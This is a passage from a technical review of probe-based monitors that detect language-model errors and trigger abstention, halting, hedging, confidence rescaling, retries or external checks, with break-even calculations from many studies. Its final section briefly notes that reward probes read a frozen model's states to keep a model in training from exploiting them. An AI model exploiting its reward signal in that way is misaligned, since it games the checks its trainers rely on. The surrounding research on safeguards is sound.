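| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 right, 75.0 wrong | 1.3 right, 9.9 wrong | 0.6 right, 10.6 wrong |

Most of the drop in wrong answers comes from answering fewer questions. On Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor removed 45.4 wrong answers, and random abstention would have removed 41.1. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the two numbers are almost equal. The probe's benefit is clearer in the number of right answers kept, which is about twice as many as under random abstention. A large percentage drop in errors is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works unless the attempt rate is also reported.

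The Llama-3.1-8B row is the least certain because the model declined about 90% of the questions without any monitor, and 2.2% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions is only about 95 answers.

### When halting is worth the loss

On Llama-3.3-70B, halting removes 11.6 right answers and 45.4 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, the monitored model scores higher than the unmonitored one when 45.4λ is more than 11.6, or when λ is above about 0.26.

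The unmonitored model is a weak baseline when errors are heavily penalized. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0, while the monitored model scores 9.6 − 9.5λ, which is negative once λ passes 1.02. At this monitor threshold, the monitored model is the best of the three options only when λ is between 0.26 and 1.02.

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed | Monitor beats no monitor above | Silence beats monitor above |
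|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55% | 83% | λ = 0.26 | λ = 1.02 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 48% | 80% | λ = 0.14 | λ = 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61% | 87% | λ = 0.07 | λ = 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 86% | λ = 0.13 | λ = 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71% | 87% | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.13 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (λ = 1), only the Llama-3.3-70B monitor scores better than never answering, by about 0.15 points per 100 questions. A lower threshold would work better with higher penalties, because conditional accuracy on this model rose as the threshold fell, but it would also lose more of the remaining 9.6 right answers.

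Obeso and colleagues report that cutting errors meaningfully also loses about half of the correct answers, and they call the method "impractical for real-world scenarios where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness".

SimpleQA also makes the break-even penalty look low, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones on it. Suppose the monitor kept its 83% recall and 55% false-alarm rate on a model that gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong. It would remove about 33 right answers and 33 wrong ones, for a break-even penalty of about 1. With 90 right and 10 wrong, it would remove about 49 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and the break-even penalty would be about 6. The two rates would probably differ on easier questions, but they would have to improve a great deal for an accurate model to benefit.

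Halting at this threshold could still be useful where a blank does little harm and an error takes effort to fix, such as when filling in optional catalogue fields that staff will later complete. It is a bad fit for a medical or legal assistant, since half of the answers that get past the monitor are still wrong.

### Halting partway through a solution

Halting has a second benefit on long solutions, because it saves the tokens that the model would have spent finishing a wrong one. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested this on math problems. They labeled every token of a training solution with the correctness of its final answer and trained a small neural network on the hidden states, so the network estimates V_t, the chance that the final answer will be right. The program halts as soon as

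V_t < r,

where r is the value of an abstention on a scale that gives a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. For a penalty λ, r is the cutoff λ/(1 + λ) from the previous section.

In the experiments, they set the threshold on held-out data so that the program would halt a chosen share of the solutions. The table converts some of their results to counts per 100 problems. The competition problems in OlympiadBench are much harder than the problems in GSM8K.

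| Model and problems | Share halted | No monitor | With halting | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 10% | 87 right, 13 wrong | 83 right, 7 wrong | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 10% | 88 right, 12 wrong | 83 right, 7 wrong | 1.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, OlympiadBench | 90% | 16 right, 84 wrong | 6.4 right, 3.6 wrong | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 90% | 43 right, 57 wrong | 9.1 right, 0.9 wrong | 0.6 |

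On the easy problems, roughly half of the halted solutions would have been right. On the hard ones, halting loses most of the right answers, but the few answers that remain are much more reliable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's conditional accuracy rises from 43% to 91%, well above anything the SimpleQA monitor reached.

Checking at every token also did better than checking once. With 90% of the solutions halted, the best method that decided from the prompt alone left 3.4 right answers on Phi-3-mini and 6.9 on the Qwen model. The best method that decided after 100 tokens left 3.3 and 7.5. Part of this advantage must come from later evidence, because a solution that is never halted has passed a check at every token, while the other methods use only the prompt or the first 100 tokens. The alarms came in the first half of the solution on average, so continuous monitoring does save tokens.

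The paper also proves that, if V_t were known exactly, this rule would never score worse than letting the model finish. It can score worse than waiting and deciding once at token k, by at most

E[ 1{τ < k} · max(0, V_{k−1} − r) ],

where τ is the token at which the rule halts. The expression covers solutions that the rule halts before token k but that would have climbed back above r by then. A further theorem makes the rule the best possible one, on the assumption that the model itself always picks the best available continuation. The forecast for such a model would never change as it wrote, so waiting could bring no new information. Real models do recover from bad stretches, and halting at the first dip then throws away right answers.

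Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, simulated halting a diffusion language model, which starts from a block of masked tokens and fills it in over many passes, here 128. An alarm therefore cancels the remaining passes instead of the remaining words. Their simulation dropped an output when the probe's estimate of its chance of being correct was below 20%.

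For LLaDA-8B, the probe correctly predicted success or failure for 73.5% of outputs in JSON, a structured data format, compared with 51.5% for always guessing the more common result. On multiple-choice science questions, the probe was only slightly better than that baseline, at 79.6% compared with 78.2%. The reported saving in the simulation was 98.4% of computation on the JSON task. This presumably means 98.4% of the passes spent on outputs that fail, since the paper's abstract uses the phrase "wasted compute". It can't mean 98.4% of all computation, because dropping that share of outputs when nearly half would have been right would make the predictions correct at most about 53% of the time, not 73.5%. Neither the accuracy nor the saving shows how many correct outputs would be lost, which a user of such a program would need to know.

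Much of the probe's early predictive skill on the JSON task also came from detecting hard tasks. When Chiu and Liu used an early score to choose the most promising of five random starts for the same task, the results did not improve (0.0 points). Stopping at that stage would mostly mean refusing hard tasks.

### Waiting until the reasoning is finished

A program that doesn't need to save tokens can let the model finish reasoning before deciding whether to accept its answer. Kirin tested this on 614 held-out answers to the synthetic logic questions, accepting only the answers that a probe scored highest. When the top 70% were accepted, 92.6% of the accepted answers were right. Ranking the answers only by surface features, such as length and token confidence, gave 88.4%.

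When the program accepts 70% of answers, it accepts 64.8 right and 5.2 wrong per 100 with the probe, and 61.9 right and 8.1 wrong without it. Both rankings accept the same number of answers, so the whole 4.2-point gain in accuracy among accepted answers comes from better selection. When the program accepts 95%, the gain can't be distinguished from noise. These percentages cover only answers with a readable final choice. Kirin left out the rest, about a quarter of the sampled answers, which often lacked a final choice because they ran out of tokens.

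This probe reads everything up to the final-answer line, by which point many answers already contain their conclusion. Kirin also tested the earlier probe, which reads only the first 48 tokens, against a baseline that used the length and token confidence of each finished answer, some features of the question, and the agreement among four sampled answers. Adding the early probe to this baseline changed the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all acceptance levels, by only 0.0004 on both the logic questions and grade-school math. The early probe is useful only to a program that must decide before the samples are finished.

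Declining to answer is much less of a problem when a person can take over. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system for a small model that runs on local hardware, where privacy rules may forbid sending hard questions to a larger commercial model. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, first answers directly. If a probe flags that answer as unreliable, the model reasons at length before answering again. If the probe also flags the final answer, the question goes to a person. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of each answer.

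On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the system got 85.7% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it was allowed to hand over 8.7% of them, it removed 32% of its wrong answers. For every 100 questions, it therefore handed over about 4.6 that it would have got wrong and about 4.1 that it would have got right. Handing over the same number at random would have caught only 1.2 wrong answers.

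If nobody answered those questions, the break-even penalty would be about 0.9, more than three times the figure for Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA. But a competent person recovers the 4.1 right answers, so the remaining loss is that person's time. Alkiek and colleagues express this loss per handover as μ, a fraction of the loss from one wrong answer. If the person makes no mistakes, the handovers are worthwhile when 8.7μ is less than 4.6, or μ is below 0.53. Handing over to a clinician who can check an answer in a minute would easily meet that condition if a wrong answer could harm a patient.

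The probe did better still on BBH, a set of general reasoning problems. Handing over 10 of 100 questions lowered wrong answers from 11.3 to 4.9, compared with 7.6 when the system ranked answers by their probability under the model. On MedQA, waiting for the finished answer gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a probe on the prompt alone.

### Making the wording less certain

A wrong answer is a confident error only if it isn't hedged, so a program can also reduce confident errors by changing how the model words its answers. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction in the hidden states that controls how much doubt the model expresses. They averaged the hidden states for questions that a model answered hesitantly, subtracted the average for questions it answered firmly, and scaled the difference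 to unit length. Adding a multiple of this vector during generation makes the wording more hesitant, and subtracting it makes the wording firmer. They use semantic entropy to guide how much doubt an answer should express.

With hesitant wording, Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors fell from 32.4 to 22.3 per 100 questions, on average across three sets of short factual questions, and its right answers fell from 48.5 to 46.4. Mistral-7B's confident errors fell from 46.9 to 29.1, and its right answers from 45.3 to 43.4. Llama lost about 0.2 right answers for each confident error removed, and Mistral lost about 0.1. These questions are different from SimpleQA's, so the figures don't show that hesitant wording works better than halting.

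The method changes how often models answer as well as how they word their answers. After the change, Llama-3.1-8B gave 25.7 wrong answers per 100 questions, 3.4 of them hedged. Hedging accounted for a third of the fall in confident errors, and the rest came with a rise in refusals from 19.1 to 27.9 per 100 questions. Mistral-7B shows nearly the same split. Because the method relies on semantic entropy, it is also likely to miss self-consistent errors.

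### Changing the confidence after the answer

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Probe-Conditioned Head Intervention, which changes the confidence a model states after its answer but not the answer itself. The model responds to each math problem in a fixed format: its reasoning, its answer, and "yes" or "no" for whether it is confident. Before the intervention, Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" for 97.5% of the problems, so its stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

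The method works on the six tokens between the answer and the "yes" or "no". These tokens are the same every time, and the program can insert them itself. As the model processes one of them, a linear probe at layer 18 estimates p, the chance that a confident answer is wrong. If p is at least 0.5, the program rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The output z of each head becomes

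z′ = (1 + (g − 1)s) · z,

where g is a number learned for that head, and s equals p when p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With g = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the head's output shrinks to 36% of its original size. With p = 0.4, nothing changes.

Li and colleagues learned the values of g using the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Training pushes this gap down when a confident answer is wrong. When the answer is right, training penalizes values of g that leave less than 70% of the original gap. A further penalty keeps g close to 1 for heads that don't help.

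Two variants were tested on 5,000 problems. One acts only on the last of the six tokens, just before the model states its confidence, and the other acts on the first five.

| Model and variant | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no intervention | – | – | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 82.2% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
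| Qwen3-4B, first five tokens | 63.3% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemma3-4B, no intervention | – | – | 26.3% |
| Gemma3-4B, last token | 52.5% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemma3-4B, first five tokens | 9.5% | 0.7% | 23.6% |

No setting achieved both the 82.2% correction rate and the 5.1% loss. The last-token variant corrects more errors, but the five-token variant changes fewer right answers and has the lower calibration error on Qwen3-4B. On Gemma3-4B, the five-token variant barely worked until Li and colleagues kept the later layers from using anything before the template except the answer. It then corrected 40.4% of the confident errors and changed 6.1% of the confident right answers.

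Neither variant can change which answers are right, because the answer is already complete when the intervention begins and the program sets the tokens that follow it. Overall accuracy and the attempt rate therefore stay the same. Suppose a model gave 75 right and 25 wrong answers, all marked "yes". At Qwen3-4B's rates, the last-token variant would leave 4.4 wrong answers marked "yes" and mark 8.1 right answers "no". The five-token variant would leave 9.2 wrong answers marked "yes" and mark 3.8 right answers "no". The reader would see all 100 answers with either variant, and SimpleQA's grading, which ignores hedges, would record no improvement.

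If the surrounding software discarded every answer marked "no", the same method would let the system abstain. The last-token variant would then remove 82% of the confident errors, along with 11% of the confident right answers. The SimpleQA monitor on Llama-3.3-70B removed 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones. The first method judges finished math solutions, while the second interrupts answers to obscure factual questions, so the gap reflects the tasks as much as the methods.

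It is also unclear how much the rescaling adds to the probe. Li and colleagues compare the rescaling with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state and changed only 0.1% of Qwen3-4B's confident errors. A harder test would be to compare it with a program that writes "no" whenever the probe's score reaches 0.5, without altering the model. Their results cover only math problems and a "yes" or "no" field, not hedges in ordinary prose.

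Whether to hide a doubtful answer or show it with a warning depends on how often such answers are right. On SimpleQA, the monitor stopped 57 of Llama-3.3-70B's answers per 100 questions, and 45.4 of them were wrong. If readers got half the usual value from a right answer marked as doubtful, showing the 11.6 right ones would gain 5.8 points. With λ = 1, showing the answers would then be better than hiding them only if the warning prevented at least 87% of the harm from the wrong ones. Among the MedQA answers that the local model handed over, 4.1 were right and 4.6 wrong, so the warning would need to prevent only about 55% of the harm.

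## Trying again after an alarm

A program can raise overall accuracy by repairing answers, but not by only withholding them. After an alarm, it can warn the model, back up and regenerate part of the answer, sample several continuations and keep one, or drop the attempt and rely on others. However, a repair can turn a right answer into a wrong one. When small open models simply tried again, they gained little or lost accuracy, even when a probe detected errors well. Larger gains came from methods that added something the first attempt lacked, such as an outside check or many more attempts.

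### Rescued answers minus broken answers

A rescued answer is a wrong answer that the intervention turns right, and a broken answer is a right one that it turns wrong. The number of right answers changes by

net gain = wrong answers × recall × rescue rate − right answers × false-alarm rate × break rate.

The rescue rate is the share of flagged wrong answers that the intervention corrects, and the break rate is the share of flagged right answers that it makes wrong.

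Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and the program retries every flagged answer. In this invented example, the monitor has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the rescue rate is 15%, and the break rate is 10%. Retrying rescues 200 × 0.7 × 0.15 = 21 answers and breaks 800 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 8, for a net gain of 13. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81.3%, and the attempt rate stays at 100%. The program interrupts 220 answers, or about 17 for each right answer gained.

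The same rates produce a loss on a more accurate model.

| Invented example, 1,000 questions | 200 wrong answers | 50 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 140 | 35 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Rescued | 21 | 5.25 |
| Broken | 8 | 9.5 |
| Net gain | +13 | −4.25 |

At these rates, retrying stops paying once the model is right more than about 91% of the time. The condition is simpler in terms of precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Retrying gains when

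precision > break rate / (rescue rate + break rate),

which is 40% in this example. The monitor's precision is 64% on the first model and 27% on the second.

A retry that raises accuracy can still be worse than abstaining. On the first model, retrying 220 answers leaves 813 right and 187 wrong in total, while replacing those 220 with "I don't know" leaves 720 right and 60 wrong. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses λ points, abstaining scores higher when λ is above 0.73.

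Counting rescued answers also requires a comparison with ordinary continuations from the same point, because a model that samples a new continuation will change some of its answers even without a warning or probe.

### Planted errors and three repairs

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether detecting an error helps predict and repair a wrong final answer. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted an error in an earlier step, such as a result that was off by one or ten times too large. A program recomputed the later steps from the wrong value, so the mistake spread as it would in a real solution. They tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them with and without extended reasoning.

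A linear probe distinguished contexts with a planted error from clean versions of the same problems with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997. When trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth, it still scored above 0.91, so it had learned more than the features of a single kind of error. But among contexts with an error, its AUROC for predicting which would lead to a wrong final answer was 0.47 to 0.53, about chance.

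The second result, the near-chance figure, is consistent across models but imprecise for each one because it is based on few cases. A response counted as a failure only if the model was wrong with the planted error and right without it. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the paper reports that a planted error lowered this by 4 to 8 points. Each model produced 258 responses, covering 86 problems in three versions, so the drop is roughly three to seven problems per model.

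Goel and colleagues then used the probe to trigger three kinds of repair. "Reprompt" adds an instruction to recheck the work. "Replace-prior" regenerates the previous step and continues from the new version. "Branch-and-pick" samples four versions of the current step at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is) and keeps the one with the lowest probe score. The table shows the combined results for 65 responses by Qwen2.5-3B.

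| Repair | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 |
| Replace-prior | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, branch-and-pick rescued four answers and broke none. This is the paper's best result for safety, but four changed answers are too few to establish that the method is safe. If rescues and breaks were equally likely, all four changes would be rescues one time in 16. Branch-and-pick used about ten times as much compute for inference.

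With replace-prior, removing an error often did not lead to the right answer. The probe raised an alarm on 96% to 100% of the responses with planted errors before the repair and on only 32% to 39% afterwards, but accuracy did not rise to match. These models fail most of the problems even from a clean start, so correcting an earlier step often leaves them with a problem they still can't solve.

The effect also varied with the kind of error. Replace-prior rescued seven answers and broke one when the planted mistake was a wrong unit, but rescued two and broke four when it was a wrong percentage base. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the repair by error type, but they don't have the classifier this would require, and their figures come from 9 to 16 responses for each type.

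### Retrying with a perfect trigger

Planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes itself. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies models' own mistakes on competition math. On 200 held-out problems, its probe separated Qwen2.5-3B's right and wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence helped little, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

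They then asked Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to revise their answers.

| Strategy | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 60% | 70% |
| Retry every answer | 57% | 67% |
| Let the probe choose between two answers | 60% | 70% |
| Retry only the wrong answers | 61% | 71% |

Retrying everything lowered the score by three percentage points. The last row uses the answer key as a perfect monitor, with no missed errors or false alarms, and this raised the score by only one point.

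These figures give a rough estimate of the rates in the net-gain formula. The 3-billion-parameter model had 40 wrong answers per 100, and the perfect trigger rescued one of them, a rescue rate of 2.5%. Retrying every answer lowered the score by three points, so if it also rescued one answer, it must have broken four of the 60 right ones, a break rate of about 7%. At those rates, about 73% of a monitor's alarms would have to be correct to break even, and no monitor could gain more than one point.

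Sampling more solutions helped, but letting the probe choose among them did not help much. With 12 solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-3B produced at least one correct solution for 88% of problems. A majority vote was correct on 75%, the solution with the best probe score on 62%, and a random solution on 56%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the majority vote was correct on 75%, the probe's choice on 70%, and a random solution on 72%.

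A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can still choose poorly because much of that score may come from recognizing hard problems, which doesn't help it choose among 12 solutions to the same problem. On problems where Qwen2.5-3B produced both right and wrong solutions, the average probe scores for the two groups differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65.

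Yuan and colleagues also tried subtracting the probe's error direction from the hidden states during generation, which changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, depending on the model and the strength of the subtraction. In another test, they mixed hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal mix cut accuracy from 65% to 0% on the smaller model and from 33% to 7% on the larger one.

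They conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it shows errors but can't be used to fix them. The mixing experiment is weak evidence for this. Hidden states from another solution belong to different words at each position, so mixing them in could ruin the text whatever role the error signal plays. Subtracting the error direction on the same problems raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which suggests that the signal does have a causal role. But the rise may be just two problems out of 15, since all of that model's percentages in this test are close to multiples of one-fifteenth. The evidence is stronger for the practical finding that none of these edits gave a reliable gain across both models.

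### Why detection need not lead to repair

An alarm indicates that an answer is probably wrong, but it doesn't locate the mistake or supply a better answer. The model has to do both to repair the answer.

In many cases the model cannot produce a better answer. Capability gaps, where the model had little chance of success from the start, made up more than half of the wrong solutions that Subhnil and colleagues studied. The model also tends to repeat self-consistent errors when it tries again. A monitor that catches more of these errors raises its recall but lowers its rescue rate.

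How far the program should back up also depends on where the mistake is. If it backs up too little, the mistake stays in the text and the model builds on it again. If it backs up too far, the model has to redo correct steps and may get them wrong. Choosing the right point is difficult because probes struggle to locate the failing step.

A false alarm does harm if the model treats it as evidence of a mistake. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) measured this on math problems, using Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3-7B. Their program pauses a solution and has the model write several questions about its own reasoning. A probe reads the hidden states before and after each question and predicts the chance that the final answer will be right. If the lowest prediction is 60% or less, a second copy of the model answers the most promising question, and the first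 copy rewrites the current step.

The more selective version, which also required a low score from a separate step-judging model, intervened in 539 of 3,839 cases. The language model had originally been wrong in 277 of them and right in 262. Accuracy rose by about 7.4 points on the first group and fell by about 7.4 points on the second, for a net gain of 0.22 points across the 539 cases. Because the gain and loss were about the same size, the program would break even at 50% precision, meaning that half its interventions were on wrong answers. Its actual precision was 51.4%.

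Some of both changes would occur without any questions, because Luo and colleagues sorted the cases by a majority vote of only a few samples. A fresh set of samples would move both groups toward the average. This exaggerates the questions' effect on each group, but accounting for it doesn't turn the near-zero net effect into a gain.

### Injected doubt

A model might fail to correct itself because it doesn't detect the error or because it can't act on a warning. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, separated these two possibilities on grade-school and competition math. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved problems step by step. After each step, they wrote two percentages for their confidence that the step was correct and that the whole solution was on track. Claude Opus 5.5, given the reference solution, located the first wrong step in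 2,017 solutions. On a separate labeled test, it had found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions.

The models did not reliably flag their own errors. At the first wrong step, their stated confidence that they were on track still averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%. It fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B and in less than 2% on the other three models. Among steps at the same position in the solution, stated confidence separated wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56.

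They did react to doubt from outside. Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The same test on error-free solutions, cut off at similar points, measured the harm from a false alarm. The table shows the results when the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work if the on-track percentage was below 50%. Each cell gives the share of correct final answers after 95%, followed by the share after 10%.

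| Model | After a wrong step | After right steps | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 21% |

The break-even precision is calculated as before, using the gain after a wrong step as the rescue rate and the loss after right steps as the break rate. The invented monitor with 140 correct alarms and 80 false ones has a precision of 64%. If these rates applied to it, it would gain about 16 right answers on Qwen, 42 on Phi-4 and only 4 on Llama, and it would lose 5 on Mistral. A monitor that helps one model can therefore hurt another of the same size.

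Llama's results show why false alarms are a problem. After a warning with a 10% figure, it used words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92% of its continuations, whether the step before the warning was wrong or right. The warning made it reconsider even when there was no error to fix.

The wording of the warning also matters. When the warning gave the 10% figure without the instruction to re-examine low-rated work, Qwen reached a right answer after a wrong step in 27.5% of its continuations, and Phi-4 did so in 24.5%. A plain sentence saying the step contained an error raised those shares to 37.0% and 43.0%. Theron didn't insert that sentence after right steps, so the sentence's break rate is unknown.

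These rescue rates are probably higher than a deployed monitor would achieve. The warning always came at the first wrong step, whereas a live monitor that checks every step can raise a false alarm before the error occurs. The tests also used only problems that the model could already solve in 15% to 85% of its attempts. Phi-4 had only 25 such problems, and its loss after right steps could be due to chance. Ordinary continuations also recovered on their own fairly often, 21.4% of the time on Qwen.

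### Backing up and regenerating

When the CUSUM monitor of Ettifouri and colleagues raises an alarm, the program goes back to around 64 tokens before the running sum last reset and deletes everything after that point. It restores the model's stored computations and the monitor's state to match. Without being told anything, the model then rewrites the passage with a temperature of 0.6, a penalty on repeated tokens and a block on the phrases that looked repetitive. The program allows up to three attempts per solution.

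The method raised the accuracy of a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model from 54.73% to 56.40% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with three runs per problem. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.47 to 2.80 points. Alarms interrupted 339 of the 1,500 solutions. The new passages corrected 53 wrong answers, made 28 correct answers wrong, and didn't change whether the other 258 were correct. The model sampled 5.14% more tokens, including the deleted ones.

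Random interventions left accuracy at 54.60%, which suggests that the timing of the alarms mattered. But the random version interrupted only 9.4% of the solutions, compared with 22.6% for the monitor, so the comparison isn't exact.

The repair's effect on accuracy depends on how it is done. In a single run, the unmonitored model scored 55.2% and the full method 56.2%. Backing up without changing the sampling settings lowered accuracy to 54.0%, and backing up with only the repetition penalty added lowered it to 52.2%. Always going back 1,024 tokens gave 56.8%, so the more elaborate way of choosing the restart point had no visible benefit.

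The gain disappeared on Omni-MATH, a set of harder problems. Accuracy went from 16.67% to 16.60%, with two answers rescued and three broken in 1,500 runs, while the model sampled 2.10% more tokens. Ettifouri and colleagues had recalibrated the threshold for this set, and alarms interrupted only 4.6% of the solutions. They suggest, but haven't tested, that the model fails on these problems because it lacks the ability to solve them rather than because it gets stuck in the loops their repair targets.

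A majority vote over five complete solutions scored much higher on MATH-500, at 70.0%, but sampled 4.84 times as many tokens as the monitored model. The CUSUM method therefore adds a point or two of accuracy for little extra computation, but it can't replace making more attempts.

### Dropping weak attempts from a vote

When a program already samples many solutions, it can stop one after an alarm without endangering the final answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, called DeepConf. For each question, the model first writes 16 complete solutions, and the program uses the lowest windowed token confidence in each to set a threshold. The model then writes more solutions, and the program stops any whose confidence falls below the threshold. It chooses the answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by confidence. Sampling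 ends when one answer has 95% of the weight or the number of solutions reaches 512.

The "high" version sets the threshold so that about 90% of the first 16 solutions would have passed, and the "low" version sets it so that about 10% would have passed. The table compares both versions with an ordinary majority vote over 512 solutions. AIME, HMMT and BRUMO are math contests with about 30 problems each, and DeepSeek-8B is a small reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

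| Model and contest | Majority vote | DeepConf-high | DeepConf-low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7%, 59% fewer tokens | 92.5%, 78% fewer tokens |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0%, 24% fewer | 77.6%, 64% fewer |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3%, 37% fewer | 92.4%, 56% fewer |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0%, 56% fewer | 97.9%, 85% fewer |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0%, 32% fewer | 92.0%, 76% fewer |

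The savings are relative to a baseline that writes 512 solutions to each problem. On AIME 2024, DeepConf-low with DeepSeek-8B used 22% of the baseline's tokens, or about as many as 112 complete solutions. A single solution was right 83.0% of the time, so a program that normally writes one answer would use about a hundred times as many tokens with DeepConf to gain 9.5 percentage points in accuracy.

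Token confidence was a weak signal in Mallappa's audit, but it can still work here because the method doesn't depend on judging every solution correctly. If the program wrongly stops a correct attempt, others usually reach the same answer. The method fails when wrong attempts are common and receive high confidence, since filtering then concentrates the vote on them. Fu and colleagues call this a key limitation, and it may explain the lower accuracy of the "low" version in two rows of the table. With 30 problems per contest, though, those drops average less than a third of a problem.

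### Checks from outside the model

*interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probe with a program that can establish that an intermediate result is wrong, in tasks with rules that a computer can check. Every few paragraphs, the software copies the unfinished reasoning to a side branch and has the model state its current result in a fixed format, such as its moves so far through a maze. A checker tests that result while the main reasoning continues. If the checker finds a violation, the software deletes everything after the branching point, inserts a description of the problem, and lets the model resume. After five failed corrections, the software returns "No solution".

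The table shows accuracy without and with the checks, then the tokens used with the checks as a share of those used without them. Z3 is a program that tests whether logical statements contradict each other, and Lean is a programming language with a strict compiler.

| Task | Check | Qwen3-30B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze questions | Legal moves and turn counts | 88.5% → 98.6%, 133% | 85.8% → 87.8%, 133% |
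| Positions on a map | Z3 | 74.7% → 87.5%, 153% | 74.9% → 85.0%, 156% |
| Reaching 24 with four numbers | Arithmetic | 95.0% → 97.2%, 62% | 83.7% → 89.1%, 94% |
| Hardest logic puzzles | Z3 | 79.2% → 89.6%, 103% | 19.3% → 26.0%, 88% |
| Writing Lean code | Compiler | 56.1% → 71.6%, 134% | 56.1% → 75.7%, 114% |
| Writing Lean specifications | Compiler | 25.4% → 37.0%, 127% | 37.6% → 44.4%, 187% |

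These gains are larger than those from any probe-triggered retry, and the checks add only a modest number of tokens. In the number game, they even saved tokens on both models, because the software could stop the reasoning as soon as the checker confirmed a complete solution.

Unlike a probe, a sound checker almost never rejects a valid result, so the false-alarm term in the net-gain formula is small. The term isn't zero, because the model may misstate its progress on the side branch. The checker's feedback also identifies the rule the model broke, which helps locate the mistake.

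When the same language model acted as the critic, most of the benefit disappeared. Qwen3-30B wrote four solutions to each of the hardest logic puzzles, and at least one was right for 97.4% of the puzzles. The solution it rated best was right for only 70.3%, compared with 79.2% for a single attempt. On Lean code, the solution chosen this way from four was right 56.6% of the time, about the same as a single attempt.

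The guarantee covers only what the checker tests. Lean code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, and the compiler may have helped mostly to fix syntax. The method also needs a checker for each task, and most factual questions have none. A web search can check names and dates, but it is slower and can be wrong.

### Correcting or retracting a claim

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report in *Features as Rewards* a large gain on long factual answers with probes alone, after training the model to respond to the alarm. They used Gemma-3-12B and prompts like those of Obeso and colleagues. One probe finds each checkable claim as the model writes it, and a second estimates whether the claim is false. If the second probe's score exceeds 0.7, the software asks the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The result goes into the answer before the model continues.

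The training is the new part. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, graded a sample of corrections and retractions, and two further probes learned to predict its grades from Gemma's hidden states. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the interventions that those probes scored highly. The reward probes use the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model in training to learn to exploit them. Their scores can also be used to choose among several interventions at run time.

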